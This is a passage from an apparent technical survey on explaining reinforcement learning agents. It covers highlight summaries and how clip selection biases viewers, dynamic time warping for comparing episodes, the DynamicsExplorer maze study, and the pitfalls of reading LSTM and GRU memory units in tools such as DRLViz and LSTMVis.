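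Amir and Amir tested the films on people. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which gave average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty participants watched films of two agents at a time, without the scores, and chose one to play for them. The odds of picking the better agent were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen clips, and 12 times as high as with the first clips of the recording. In a second experiment with 48 people, the diverse version helped most with the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart. Participants often mentioned a clip in which the weaker of the two got eaten.

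### Ranking whole episodes

A film of separate moments does not show how an agent gets from one to the next. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, therefore score entire episodes. They multiply the gap between the best and worst action values, $\Delta Q(s)$, by a second term $R(s,a)$ and average the product over the episode $\tau$:

$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \Delta Q(s)\, R(s,a)$$

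Several versions of $R$ were tested, including how decisive the policy was and how much better the chosen action was than the average one. The best results came from a measure of closeness to the goal, which divides the value of the current state by the value of the final state and ignores the sign.

The tests used episodes collected throughout training, so they included both good and bad runs. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five top-ranked episodes had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. Ranking by $\Delta Q$ alone picked episodes with an average reward of 117 that ran until the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, where a jointed arm has to swing up, the episodes differed little in length (68.8 steps against 70.0).

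Finding the five highest-reward episodes is a weak test of an explanation, because the log already holds every episode's reward and sorting by that column would find them. The formula's "closeness" term is also larger farther from the goal in Acrobot, where the agent loses one point per step. A state 50 steps from the goal has a value of about −50, and a state one step away has a value of about −1. If the final state's value is −1, the term is 50 at the first state and 1 at the second. Averaging can also hide a critical moment. A 100-step episode with one critical gap of 60 and a gap of 1 everywhere else has a mean gap of 1.59, so it ranks below an uneventful episode with a gap of 2 throughout.

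After ranking the episodes, Clifford F and colleagues test the selected one, which is the more useful part of the method. They return to each state in the episode, force the agent to take a different action and then let the policy continue. In Acrobot, every alternative to their top-ranked episode took longer than the original. Some alternatives to the episode picked by $\Delta Q$ alone were shorter, so the agent could have done better there. An analyst can run the same check on a failed episode to find the last point at which another action would have prevented the failure, provided the simulator can return to a saved state. The researchers found the ranking less informative for a fully trained agent, whose episodes are nearly all equally good, and suggest examining a few critical states within one episode instead.

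### How the selection changes what viewers believe

Any selection leaves something out, and viewers tend to assume that what they haven't seen resembles what they have. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the clips from the start of the recording were most misleading for the pair of agents furthest apart in skill. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers saw the best agent take risks early on and judged it reckless. Viewers' confidence also did not indicate their accuracy. For one pair of agents, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no surer of their choices.

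Sequeira and Gervasio measured the bias directly in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They built three agents for Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and then a river. One was well tuned, one reacted to cars from too far away, and one had learned to avoid water so strongly that it never crossed the river. They chose clips in 11 ways and asked people how far each agent could get and how much help it needed. They compared 77 people's answers with the agents' records over 2,000 games. The table gives the error in viewers' relative ratings of the three agents, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

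| Clips shown | Error for level reached | Error for help needed |
|---|---|---|
| Common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half of each | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Common situations showed how far each agent usually got, and rare ones showed how it failed. Seeing only one set would have seriously misled someone who wanted to know what the other showed.

Choosing clips by success or failure caused a different bias. Viewers judged the level the well-tuned agent could reach more accurately from clips of its most favourable moments (an error of 0.27) than from clips of its least favourable ones (0.56). The reverse was true for the agent with the badly set vision, where the most favourable clips gave an error of 0.95 and the least favourable 0.48. An analyst would therefore have to know how good the agent is to know which clips are fair. Viewers shown one clip of every type were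 the least confident and still judged poorly, perhaps because half their clips showed rare or uncertain moments.

Separate films of two agents are also a poor basis for comparing them. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) showed people HIGHLIGHTS films of an expert Frogger agent, which averaged 110,000 points, and a mid-level one, which averaged 50,000. Many viewers thought the expert was indecisive, which Amitai and Amir traced to a single clip of the frog hopping back and forth between logs. In a driving task, all the clips of one agent happened to show it in the same lane, which made its priorities hard to judge.

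Their alternative runs both agents through the same situations. One agent plays, and at each step the software checks what the other would do. When the two differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps while the software records the result. The game then returns to the point of disagreement and the first agent continues. The software ranks disagreements by the difference in value between the two end points, using both agents' estimates combined. A disagreement over whether to overtake on the left or the right scores low if the car ends up in the same place either way. The agents then swap roles, because the one in control determines which situations arise. With these paired clips, people identified the better Frogger agent significantly more often. Chance could still mislead them, as in some driving clips where the lane ahead of one agent happened to be empty, so it drove fast and looked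 careless about keeping its distance.

The same issue arises when a developer retrains an agent and wants to know whether it has improved. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct an agent's moves on a grid and then choose between the old policy and an updated one. One group saw both policies on the board they had just corrected, and the other saw them on a board where the two policies' scores differed most. When the update had made the agent worse overall, the second group chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time and the first group 42.0 per cent. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. But the first group was better at recognising an improvement on the board they had corrected (89.8 per cent against 77.7). Replaying the case that prompted a fix is therefore useful for checking the fix, but it is a poor way to find damage elsewhere.

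Some of this bias is avoidable. Whoever makes a film can state how each clip was selected and how often such situations occur, and can include a few clips drawn at random. Sequeira and Gervasio also suggest giving viewers figures for the agent's overall performance, which they deliberately hid in their own study.

### Summaries for people without training in reinforcement learning

*Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) reduces an episode to a short row of pictures that people can understand without knowing about action values. A network compresses each game image into a short list of numbers from which it can redraw the image. Similar images get similar numbers, so an episode becomes a path through a space of images. A clustering algorithm groups images that are close in both appearance and time. The network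 redraws the middle of each group as one picture, and the software links the pictures in time order.

The viewer can see the pictures in a "slider", a row that runs from left to right, or on a "map" that places similar situations near each other and joins them with lines. In both views, each picture is a reconstruction of a typical moment, not an original frame. The clustering forms a group only when enough points lie close together, so a decisive event that lasts one or two frames may not appear in either view.

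Nine people with a background in computer science but not in reinforcement learning tried the system. For each of five Atari games, they watched a recording and had to pick the matching run from six, each by a different agent. They did this once with the abstracted pictures and once with full animations. Takagi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy and concluded that the two were comparable. Nine answers per game are too few to establish that, since even a drop from nine correct answers to five would not have been significant by the test they used. The participants' comments are more informative. Most liked the slider because they could go through it at their own pace, but opinion on the map was divided, and several found it cluttered or hard to follow. One said the omitted frames forced viewers to make "a mental leap".

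### Aligning two runs by stretching time

Comparing two episodes step by step fails when one runs slower than the other. *Dynamic time warping* solves this by letting one step in the first episode match several steps in the second, as long as the order stays the same. It finds the matching with the smallest total difference.

Suppose a robot tilts a maze by 0, 1 and 2 degrees in run A, and by 0, 0, 1 and 3 degrees in run B. The algorithm fills in a table $D$ with a row for each step of A and a column for each step of B:

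$$D_{i,j} = |p_i - q_j| + \min\left(D_{i-1,j-1},\; D_{i-1,j},\; D_{i,j-1}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the value at step $i$ of A and $q_j$ is the value at step $j$ of B. Each cell holds the difference between these two values plus the smallest total among the cells above, to the left and diagonally above-left. Cells at the edge use the neighbours they have, and the first cell holds only the difference.

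| | B: 0 | B: 0 | B: 1 | B: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **A: 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **A: 2** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right cell gives the distance between the runs, which is 1. Starting there and repeatedly moving to the smallest neighbour recovers the matching, which pairs A's 0 with both of B's zeros, 1 with 1, and 2 with 3. B's extra step of waiting added nothing to the distance, which all comes from the last pair, where B tilted one degree further.

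When each step is a vector, such as a ball's position or a hidden state, the straight-line distance between the two vectors replaces $|p_i - q_j|$. If a vector mixes metres and degrees, the degrees will usually dominate the distance unless the analyst rescales them. Long runs also accumulate larger totals than short ones, so some researchers divide the total by the number of matched pairs, which gives 0.25 for the four pairs in the example. The method needs a numerical distance between steps, which is easy to define for joint angles and much harder for a language model's tool calls.

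### Finding a short pattern inside a long run

An analyst who has found something odd in one episode will want to know where else it occurs. Ordinary warping is unsuitable for this because it has to match every step of both sequences. For example, the episode (0, 1, 2, 0) contains the pattern (1, 2), but the distance between them is 3, because the first 0 must match the 1, which adds 1, and the last 0 must match the 2, which adds 2.

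*Subsequence* warping removes the penalty for skipping the start of the episode. Each cell in the first row holds only its own difference, without adding the value of the cell to its left. The other rows follow the same rule as before.

| | Episode: 0 | Episode: 1 | Episode: 2 | Episode: 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pattern: 1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Pattern: 2** | 3 | 1 | **0** | 2 |

The bottom row gives the distance between the pattern and its best match ending at each step of the episode. Its lowest value is the 0 under the episode's 2. The diagonal path back from there leads to the 0 under the episode's 1, so the pattern matches steps 2 and 3 exactly. The steps after the match add nothing to the distance either, because the search can stop at any column.

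He and colleagues report every match with a cost below a user-set limit. With a limit of 1.5, this example would return two matches for the same event, one ending at step 3 with a cost of 0 and one ending at step 2 with a cost of 1. Counting matches will therefore overstate the number of events unless the software keeps only the best match from each overlapping group.

### How warping hides a late reaction

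Warping treats differences in speed as unimportant, which is wrong when the fault is a delay. In this invented example, two cars meet a pedestrian at step 3.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in view | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Speed of the first car | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed of the second car | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The first car stops one step after the pedestrian appears, and the second stops after three. Compared step by step, their speeds differ by a total of 10, but the warping distance is zero because the first car's speed at step 3 can match the second car's speed at steps 3, 4 and 5. A search that used the warping distance to find runs like the first car's safe one would return the second car's dangerous run as a perfect match.

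Adding the pedestrian to the comparison doesn't help. Both cars pass through the same three situations in the same order: driving on a clear road, driving with a pedestrian in view, and standing still with a pedestrian in view. They differ only in how long the second situation lasts, and warping discards that difference.

One solution is to line up the runs at the moment the pedestrian appears and compare them from there without warping. Another is to limit how far apart matched steps can be. With a limit of one step, the distance between the two cars rises to 5. The analyst can also plot the matching itself. Where one step in the first run matches a long stretch of the second, the second run was slower, and the length of the stretch gives the delay.

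*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) compares methods for detecting robot failures, including a smoothed form of warping that scores a run by its distance from the nearest expert demonstration. The paper describes this method as highly resilient to shifts in speed, which is an advantage if a robot pours a drink correctly but slowly, but a drawback if it has to catch something.

### Finding a fault in 120 maze runs

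DynamicsExplorer, a 2020 tool by He and colleagues, combined grouping, alignment and search in one investigation. The researchers used it to study a policy that tilted a maze to roll a ball through gates in a series of rings to the centre. The policy received camera images, kept an LSTM state of 256 values and chose among five actions: four tilts and doing nothing. They trained it in a simulator for four million iterations with friction fixed at one value. They wanted to use it on a real robot, where the friction is unknown, so they tested it with 12 starting positions around the outer ring and ten friction values from zero to twice the training value.

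To get an overview of the 120 episodes, they grouped the ball's paths. They did not use warping for this. For each point on path $T_i$ they found the nearest point on path $T_j$ and averaged the distances:

$$d_m(T_i,T_j) = \operatorname*{mean}_{p \in T_i}\; \min_{q \in T_j} \lVert p - q \rVert$$

They did the same from $T_j$ to $T_i$ and averaged the two results. The software then repeatedly merged the most similar paths into groups until it reached a threshold set by the user. It drew each group as a shaded region covering the area its paths most often crossed. The distance measure works for paths of any length but ignores time, so if one ball rolls from left to right and another rolls back along the same line, the distance between their paths is zero.

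Beside the map, a second chart had vertical axes for friction, distance travelled, number of frames and speed, with a band across them for each group. It supplied some of the timing information missing from the map, and two kinds of failure stood out. In some episodes, the ball covered little distance but used all 400 frames because it had got stuck in an outer ring, and friction in these runs was relatively high. In others, the ball travelled a long way in few frames because it had rolled past the gate it should have entered. These runs had relatively low friction, as expected, but they also started mainly from the top right corner of the maze. This surprised the expert who had developed the policy, because he had assumed that overshooting would not depend on the starting position.

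The team used warping to align an overshooting run with a successful one from a similar position, and found the extra tilt just before the gate. They then resumed training with the ball always starting in the top right corner. After 300 further steps, they repeated the tests with the same starting positions and friction values, and the overshooting had stopped. Training from random starting positions took around 10,000 more steps to fix the same fault. This is good evidence that the team had located the problem with the overview, although it comes from one policy and one maze, and the retest covered only the conditions that had revealed the fault.

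Next, the researchers looked for the fault in the network's memory. They took an overshooting run from the original policy and the run from the repaired policy with the same start and friction, then subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The two sets were very similar until just before the ball passed the gate, when several of the principal components described earlier, which combine the 256 values, diverged. The team then searched every episode from both policies for the pattern in those components. The six closest matches all came from the original policy, and in each one the ball overshot at the same gate.

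He and colleagues took this as confirmation that the pattern contributed to the overshooting, but the search supports only the weaker conclusion that the two occur together. The policy needs to track the ball, so its hidden state probably contains the ball's position and speed, and similar hidden states would occur whenever a ball approached that gate too fast. The pattern could therefore reflect the coming overshoot without causing it. The researchers had also picked the components because they differed between a run that overshot and one that did not. To test for a cause, they would have had to change those components during a run and see whether the ball still missed the gate, but they left direct changes to the hidden state for future work.

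The researchers used a second search to investigate what individual components represented. They started with four steps in which the policy repeated one tilt near a gate. A query with a single component returned moments with the same actions but with the ball elsewhere in the maze. They then chose the two components that differed most between the original moment and one of these false matches. A query with those two returned eight stretches with the same actions and ball position, and both components also contributed strongly to the choice of that tilt. The two components seemed to encode this situation, but the researchers could not extend the result to the rest of the maze. They concluded that such links between components and the environment held only for specific trajectories. They also listed as limitations of the tool that an expert had to find each pattern by hand before searching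 for it, and that the analysis left out the LSTM's cell state, its longer-term memory.

### What has followed

Robotics researchers have since used subsequence search to find training data. *STRAP* (2024) cuts demonstrations of a new task into short pieces and searches a large collection of older recordings for the closest matches to each one. It compares images using features from a large pretrained model, so the recordings don't have to share a coordinate system. The policy then trains on the new and retrieved data together. *COLLAGE* (2025) applies the same kind of search. *HAND Me the Data* (2025) uses the path of a person's hand as the query and matches it against recordings of a robot moving objects. These recordings have no task labels. An analyst could look for failures in the same way, by tracing a suspicious movement by hand and searching for every episode that contains it.

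Warping is also now commonly used to group runs, including to cluster paths, which He and colleagues did without it. *FineVLA* (2026) uses it to thin out robot datasets in which many demonstrations differ only in speed or small shifts of position, keeping representative examples from each group. *SAFECAST* (2026) rejects a new run if its path is too close to one already selected for the same task and outcome. It compares successes and failures separately, so it doesn't reject a failure for closely resembling a success.

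The number of groups depends heavily on the threshold, the distance beyond which groups are no longer merged. *Learning from the Test* (2026) clustered failed runs to count the distinct kinds of failure. It set the threshold at 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the largest distance between groups, and the count fell with each increase. For a simulated two-legged walker, there were still hundreds of groups at 30 per cent. Saying that an agent fails "in five ways" therefore means little without the threshold, and an analyst should check whether the groups that matter still appear when the threshold changes.

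Comparing policies also requires a baseline, because two runs of the same policy rarely follow identical paths. A difference between two policies is notable only if it exceeds that variation. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore compares the paths of robot hands both between and within policies. It also groups the pairs of paths by outcome, because two successful runs may differ in other ways than a successful run and a failed one. The paper deliberately sets no distance threshold for classifying a path as a particular type of failure.

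The search through hidden states has changed more. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) starts with internal features that already have names, so the analyst doesn't have to pick out components by eye. At every step it records five numbers for each feature, including whether the feature is active and how often it has recently switched on and off. In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the feature for closing the gripper became active early, the features for being near the bowl and for holding it never became active, and the feature for moving down switched on and off repeatedly. A monitor uses these records to raise an alarm during the run once its score stays above a threshold for several frames in a row.

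This method keeps the timing that warping discards. To train the monitor, the researchers had to mark when each failed episode began to go wrong. By one of their criteria, this is the step by which a fixed share of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never did. A robot that hesitates in front of the bowl until the episode ends therefore counts as failing from the moment it falls behind, even if it never makes a wrong movement.

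## Reading an agent's memory unit by unit

An expert had to spot a pattern in the LSTM's memory by eye before He and colleagues could search their maze runs for it. People usually look for such patterns in a heat map of the hidden state, in which each row shows how one number, or *unit*, changes over the episode. The Doom agent in DRLViz has 128 units and episodes of up to 525 steps, so its heat map can have up to 67,200 coloured cells.

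The rows appear in the order the network stores them, which is arbitrary, so two units that always change together can sit a hundred rows apart. Tools therefore let the user sort the rows, and the sorting rule largely determines which units people look at.

### What each sorting rule brings to the top

Jaunet and colleagues let the user sort by total activity or by total change. For unit $i$ in an episode of $n$ steps, these are

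$$\text{activity}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n} |h_{t,i}|, \qquad \text{change}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n-1} |h_{t+1,i} - h_{t,i}|$$

Sorting by stability reverses the change-score order, so the steadiest rows come first. Another sorting rule compares a unit's average during a selected period with its average elsewhere.

Suppose an agent picks up a key at step 4 of a six-step episode. Here are four invented units.

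| Unit | Values over six steps | Activity | Change | Average of steps 4–6 against steps 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 throughout | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7, −0.7, 0.7, −0.7, 0.7, −0.7 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 0.47 |
| D | 0 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit B looks like a record of the key, but it ranks third by activity, second by change and third by stability, behind a unit that never varies and a unit that does nothing. It ranks first only when comparing averages, which requires the analyst to suspect already that something happened at step 4.

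Sorting units by how much they change gives a high rank to those that oscillate quickly, even if they are uninformative. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes one network whose units swung up and down about every four steps through episodes of roughly 500 steps, and concludes that they held little information about the task.

Neuroscientists often sort cells by when their activity peaks, and *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (2024) does the same for the units of agents that have to judge time intervals. Plotted in this order, with one row per unit, the activity forms a diagonal band, as if the units fired one after another like the "time cells" of an animal's brain. Random numbers sorted this way also produce a diagonal, because every row has a peak somewhere and the sorting lines the peaks up. An analyst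 can check whether the sequence is real by sorting the units on half of the episodes and plotting the other half in the same order.

### Why a row keeps its colour

A row that stays orange for 200 steps looks like a stored fact. In a GRU, each unit updates by the rule

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde{h}_t$$

where the *update gate* $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\tilde{h}_t$ is a candidate value that the network computes from the new observation and the old state. When $z_t$ is close to 0, the unit keeps its old value, which is storage in the ordinary sense. When $z_t$ is close to 1, the unit takes a fresh value at every step, and its row may stay orange only because the health pack is still on the screen. The heat map looks the same in both cases. Logging the gate helps to separate them, and so does checking whether the row keeps its colour after the item leaves the view.

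A unit can hold a value for many steps only if its gate stays almost shut. With $z_t = 0.01$ and a candidate value of zero at every step, the unit retains 90 per cent of its value after ten steps but only 5 per cent after 300.

An LSTM unit can store a value even while its row in a plot of the hidden state is grey. The unit keeps this value in a separate cell state $C_t$, and an output gate $o_t$ controls how much of it appears in the hidden state, $h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$. If $C_t$ is 1.5 and the gate is at 0.02, the hidden state is 0.02. If the gate opens to 0.9, the hidden state jumps to 0.81, although the stored value has not changed. Someone who plotted only $h_t$ would therefore think the memory formed when the gate opened.

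Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, plotted the gates and the cell state together. Their network predicts the next word of a text. After "the boys near the car" it should favour "greet" over "greets", so it has to retain the subject's number past a second noun. In the units that did this, the cell took a new value at the subject, the forget gate preserved that value, and the input gate blocked input from the second noun. They averaged each curve over 600 sentences of the same form and added error bars, so the plots depend less on the quirks of any one sentence.

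A row may reliably store something even if the network's memory was never trained. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, gave agents recurrent networks with random weights, froze them, and trained only the layers around them. These agents could recall a cue over hundreds of steps, and on most tasks they matched agents whose memory had been trained. In the interval-timing study, however, agents with frozen LSTMs failed to learn the task. A random network mixes everything it receives into all of its units, so some of its rows will change when an item appears. A simple control is to feed the same episodes to an untrained copy of the network and see whether its heat map has equally convincing rows.

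### Selecting a pattern and finding its matches

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) tried a heat map in an early prototype of *LSTMVis*. They dropped it because it did not scale to large states, encouraged comparisons between neighbouring rows, and showed values by hue, which people read less accurately than position. They instead drew each unit as a line above the text that the network was reading, but found more than 500 lines hard to analyse as a whole.

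Their tool starts from the user's guess about the text. The user selects a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold $\ell$. A unit counts as "on" at a word if its value is at least $\ell$, and the tool lists the units that stay on throughout the phrase. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 shortens the list. The user can shorten it further by requiring the units to be off at the word before the phrase, the word after it, or both. This removes units like A in the table above, which are on all the time.

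The tool then looks for other places where the same units are on. For a candidate stretch from step $a$ to step $b$, it collects

$$S_2 = \{\,c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\,\}$$

and counts how many of these units also belong to the selected set $S_1$. If two stretches tie, the one with fewer extra units wins. Suppose the selected units are 3, 8 and 20. A stretch with exactly those units on comes first, a stretch with 3, 8, 20 and 41 comes next, and a stretch with only 3 and 8 comes last. The user sees the 50 best matches, one to a row, and can colour them with other labels such as parts of speech. The matches can be longer or shorter than the original phrase.

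When Strobelt and colleagues selected a noun phrase while examining a network trained on newspaper text, nearly all the matches were noun phrases, although nobody had taught the network any grammar. To test this further, they computed the set of active units for every labelled noun and verb phrase in part of the text, and found that these sets separated noun phrases from verb phrases.

In newspaper text, single units seldom had a clear meaning, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets or commas. In a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, one unit switched on at the start of a familiar progression and stayed on until the progression resolved. The researchers attributed this to the songs' more regular long-term structure. A game in which an agent collects four items in a fixed order is closer in structure to the songs than to newspaper text.

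The procedure works on any state that changes over time, so it can be used on frames instead of words. But its definition of "on" leaves out negative values. The unit that Lakretz and colleagues found for singular subjects has a cell value below −1 when it stores one, so LSTMVis would count it as off. Searching again with the sign of every value reversed would find it.

### Three experts and a Doom player

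DRLViz applied this kind of inspection to an agent that acts. Its Doom player has to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue soul-sphere, in that order. Each correct item adds 0.5 points, and a wrong one subtracts 0.25 and ends the episode. The walls, the items and the starting point change every episode. Because the agent sees only what is in front of it, it needs memory to know what it has collected.

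Jaunet and colleagues gave three researchers a ten-minute demonstration and then about 35 minutes each with the recorded episodes. One of the researchers had designed the agent and the task and been the main collaborator on the tool.

He selected the stretch between the health pack and the soul-sphere and sorted the rows by change. Two units turned blue four steps before the agent picked up the pack, stayed blue throughout the stretch, and were grey for the rest of the episode. He called them *flags*, units that store a yes or a no, and suggested that they meant "health pack collected, now find the soul-sphere". But a record of the pickup could not start before the pickup, so the units may have registered that the agent was about to reach the pack, or that it had nearly finished. These explanations are hard to tell apart in a single episode.

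Another expert sorted the units by stability and found one that became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until the agent had collected both the health pack and the red armour. He interpreted it as "has seen the health pack". That was still true when the unit switched off, so "seen and still needed" fits its activity better.

The remaining expert found a unit that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange afterwards. He interpreted it as "has seen the green armour", then opened other episodes.

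| Armour in view at the start | The unit's colour |
|---|---|
| Red | Blue, then orange once the green armour appears |
| None | Grey |
| Green | Orange throughout |

If the unit recorded only whether the agent had seen the green armour, the red and the empty starts should have looked alike. The expert concluded that it recorded having seen either armour. Because it stayed orange after the agent collected the green armour and before it reached the red one, he added that it also recorded that pickup. The colours also fit a simpler account, in which orange means the agent has seen the green armour, blue means it has seen only the red, and grey means it has seen neither. A useful test would be an episode in which the agent starts with no armour in view and then meets the red one, since the row should turn blue.

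This expert was right to look at more episodes, because with 128 rows to choose from, some will look like convincing flags by chance. If a unit's sign at the T-maze junction were random, it would still match the light across four episodes one time in eight, since either sign could stand for left. Among 128 such units, about 16 would match perfectly. Over 20 episodes, the chance that even one of them would match is about 1 in 4,000. However, more episodes do not help when two events always occur together in the task. The agent always collects the health pack after the red armour, so a unit that counts items and a unit that records the health pack will agree however many successful runs the analyst checks.

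The task's designer, who had spotted the long run of right turns described earlier, later saw the agent return to the same dead end and escape in the same way. He concluded that the agent had not stored the dead end. But the second visit shows only that the agent did not avoid the place, so it may have stored the location without using it. The experts' shared conclusion, that the agent remembers which items it has collected but not where everything is, has a similar weakness. A location spread thinly over 50 units would be almost invisible in a heat map, whereas a flag for a collected item is easy to spot because one row changes colour once.

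The experts liked the tool, but one felt "overwhelmed at first", and all three found it hard to zoom in on a few rows without losing track of them. Two had trouble understanding some of the sorting rules. The experts rated a different view most useful, a t-SNE projection that draws each step's whole memory as a dot. One proposed sorting the rows by an event, such as an item coming into view.

Researchers outside reinforcement learning had already linked units to inputs in this way. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, computed each unit's expected response to each word and grouped units with the words they responded to. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast*, adapted the idea to networks that predict air pollution in Hong Kong from many named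 measurements. They split each measurement into ranges and compared a unit's values across those ranges. If the values differ between strong and light wind, the unit probably responds to wind. The same comparison would suit a robot's joint angles and forces, though it can still identify the wrong sensor when two sensors' readings rise and fall together.

### What a bright row does not show

A memory unit's activity is a poor guide to its influence on an agent's decisions, because of how the agent turns its memory into an action. Jaunet and colleagues nevertheless describe the most active units as those "most involved in decisions". They argue that modern training methods make it very unlikely that a large value goes unused.

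In the Doom player, as in many agents, one layer converts the hidden state $h$ into a score for each action, $s = Wh + b$. Written out for action $a$,

$$s_a = b_a + \sum_j W_{aj}\,h_j$$

Unit $j$ therefore contributes its value times its *readout weight* $W_{aj}$. A value of 2 with a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.2, while a value of 0.5 with a weight of 1 contributes 0.5. The heat map gives the stronger colour to the unit that matters less. (A GRU's values stay between −1 and 1, so a 2 would have to come from another kind of state, but the arithmetic is the same.)

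The contribution to one score is not enough either. The agent converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_a = e^{s_a} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$. Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = s_a - s_b = (b_a - b_b) + \sum_j (W_{aj} - W_{bj})\,h_j$$

Only differences between the scores affect the choice. Here are three invented units in an agent that can turn left or right and has no biases.

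| Unit | Value | Weight for left | Weight for right | Left score minus right score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.18 |
| R | 0.2 | 2 | −2 | 0.80 |

The two scores differ by 0.98, which gives a 73 per cent probability of turning left. Unit P adds 2.7 to both scores, so setting it to zero leaves the probability unchanged. Setting unit R to zero lowers it to 54 per cent, although R has the faintest row on the map.

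An analyst who has the weights can draw a better heat map by colouring each cell with $(W_{aj} - W_{bj})\,h_{t,j}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two most likely actions. The change in this product between steps 199 and 200 is more useful for explaining why the agent turned at step 200 and not at step 199, because a unit that held the same value at both steps cannot account for the difference. If the agent has nonlinear layers between its memory and its action scores, the product no longer gives each unit's exact contribution to the difference between the two scores.

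Lakretz and colleagues found their number units by setting each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn. Without the plural unit, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" fell from 92 to 48 per cent. Without the singular unit, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural second noun fell from 87 to 54 per cent. They then used readout weights to check these units. The singular unit stores singular subjects as negative numbers and has negative weights to singular verbs, so the product is positive and raises those verbs' scores. Its weights to singular and plural verbs fall into two separate groups, unlike those of arbitrary units.

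### Units that act later, or not at all

A unit can be essential even if its readout weights are all zero. Suppose unit 1 of the T-maze agent stores the light as +1 or −1, but no action's score depends on it directly. When the junction appears, the network copies unit 1's previous value into unit 2, which has a large readout weight for turning. Without unit 1, the agent could only guess which way to turn. A GRU allows this because every unit's gates and candidate value depend on the whole previous state.

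Lakretz and colleagues found a unit in their network that tracks whether the sentence is still inside an embedded phrase. Its readout weights do not separate singular from plural verbs, but it has strong connections to the units that store the subject's number. A chart of contributions to the current output would not show its role.

Conversely, a change in an agent's scores may not change its behaviour. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes earlier work on a Minecraft agent in which removing one part of the network clearly changed the scores for "attack" relative to other actions, but the agent completed its tasks as well as before. In the paper's own tests, removing parts of the network did not change the probability of attacking when the agent was already certain. Softmax explains much of this. With two actions, adding 1 to the difference in scores raises a probability of 50 per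 cent to 73 per cent, but 99.9 per cent only to 99.96 per cent.

### Keeping half the memory

Jaunet and colleagues tested whether a Doom agent needs all 512 of its memory units by keeping only the half with the highest activity. The agent survived for an average of 493.92 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the 503.98 it averaged with its full memory.

This agent clearly had more memory than it needed. The test does not show that activity identifies the important units, because the paper reports no comparison with a random half, which might have worked as well. The test is also biased in the rule's favour if the removed units are set to zero, because these were the least active units, so most were already near zero and removing them hardly changes the state. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) recommends replacing a memory value with its average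 instead, since the rest of the network may rely on a constant that setting the value to zero would remove. A stronger test would do this and compare the most active half with a random half and with the half whose contributions to the scores vary most.

### From raw units to named features

*Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach with DRLIVE, a tool for agents that play Atari games. DRLIVE summarises long episodes, sorts the units of the hidden and cell states by several measures, and lets the user alter the agent's input and watch the response. The user can therefore run small experiments instead of just looking for coincidences. The developers tested the tool in case studies with several deep learning experts.

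However, altering the input does not isolate the effect of a single unit. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives individual units in a blackjack agent names such as "high sum". Changing the player's hand from 20 to 14 switched that unit off and changed the action from "stick" to "hit". The paper treats this as confirmation that the unit explains the decision. But 14 is a much weaker hand than 20, so the action could have changed for reasons that do not involve this unit, such as possible changes in other units. To show that this unit matters, one would have to change it directly while keeping the hand the same.

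Most recent work on large robot policies no longer reads raw units. These networks represent more things than they have units, so they spread each thing over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. This is called *superposition*. Researchers now often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each vector of values as a combination of a few *features* from a much larger set. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), for example, uses 2,048 features and allows 64 of them to be active at once. The chart still shows time along the horizontal axis, but each row shows a feature instead of a unit.

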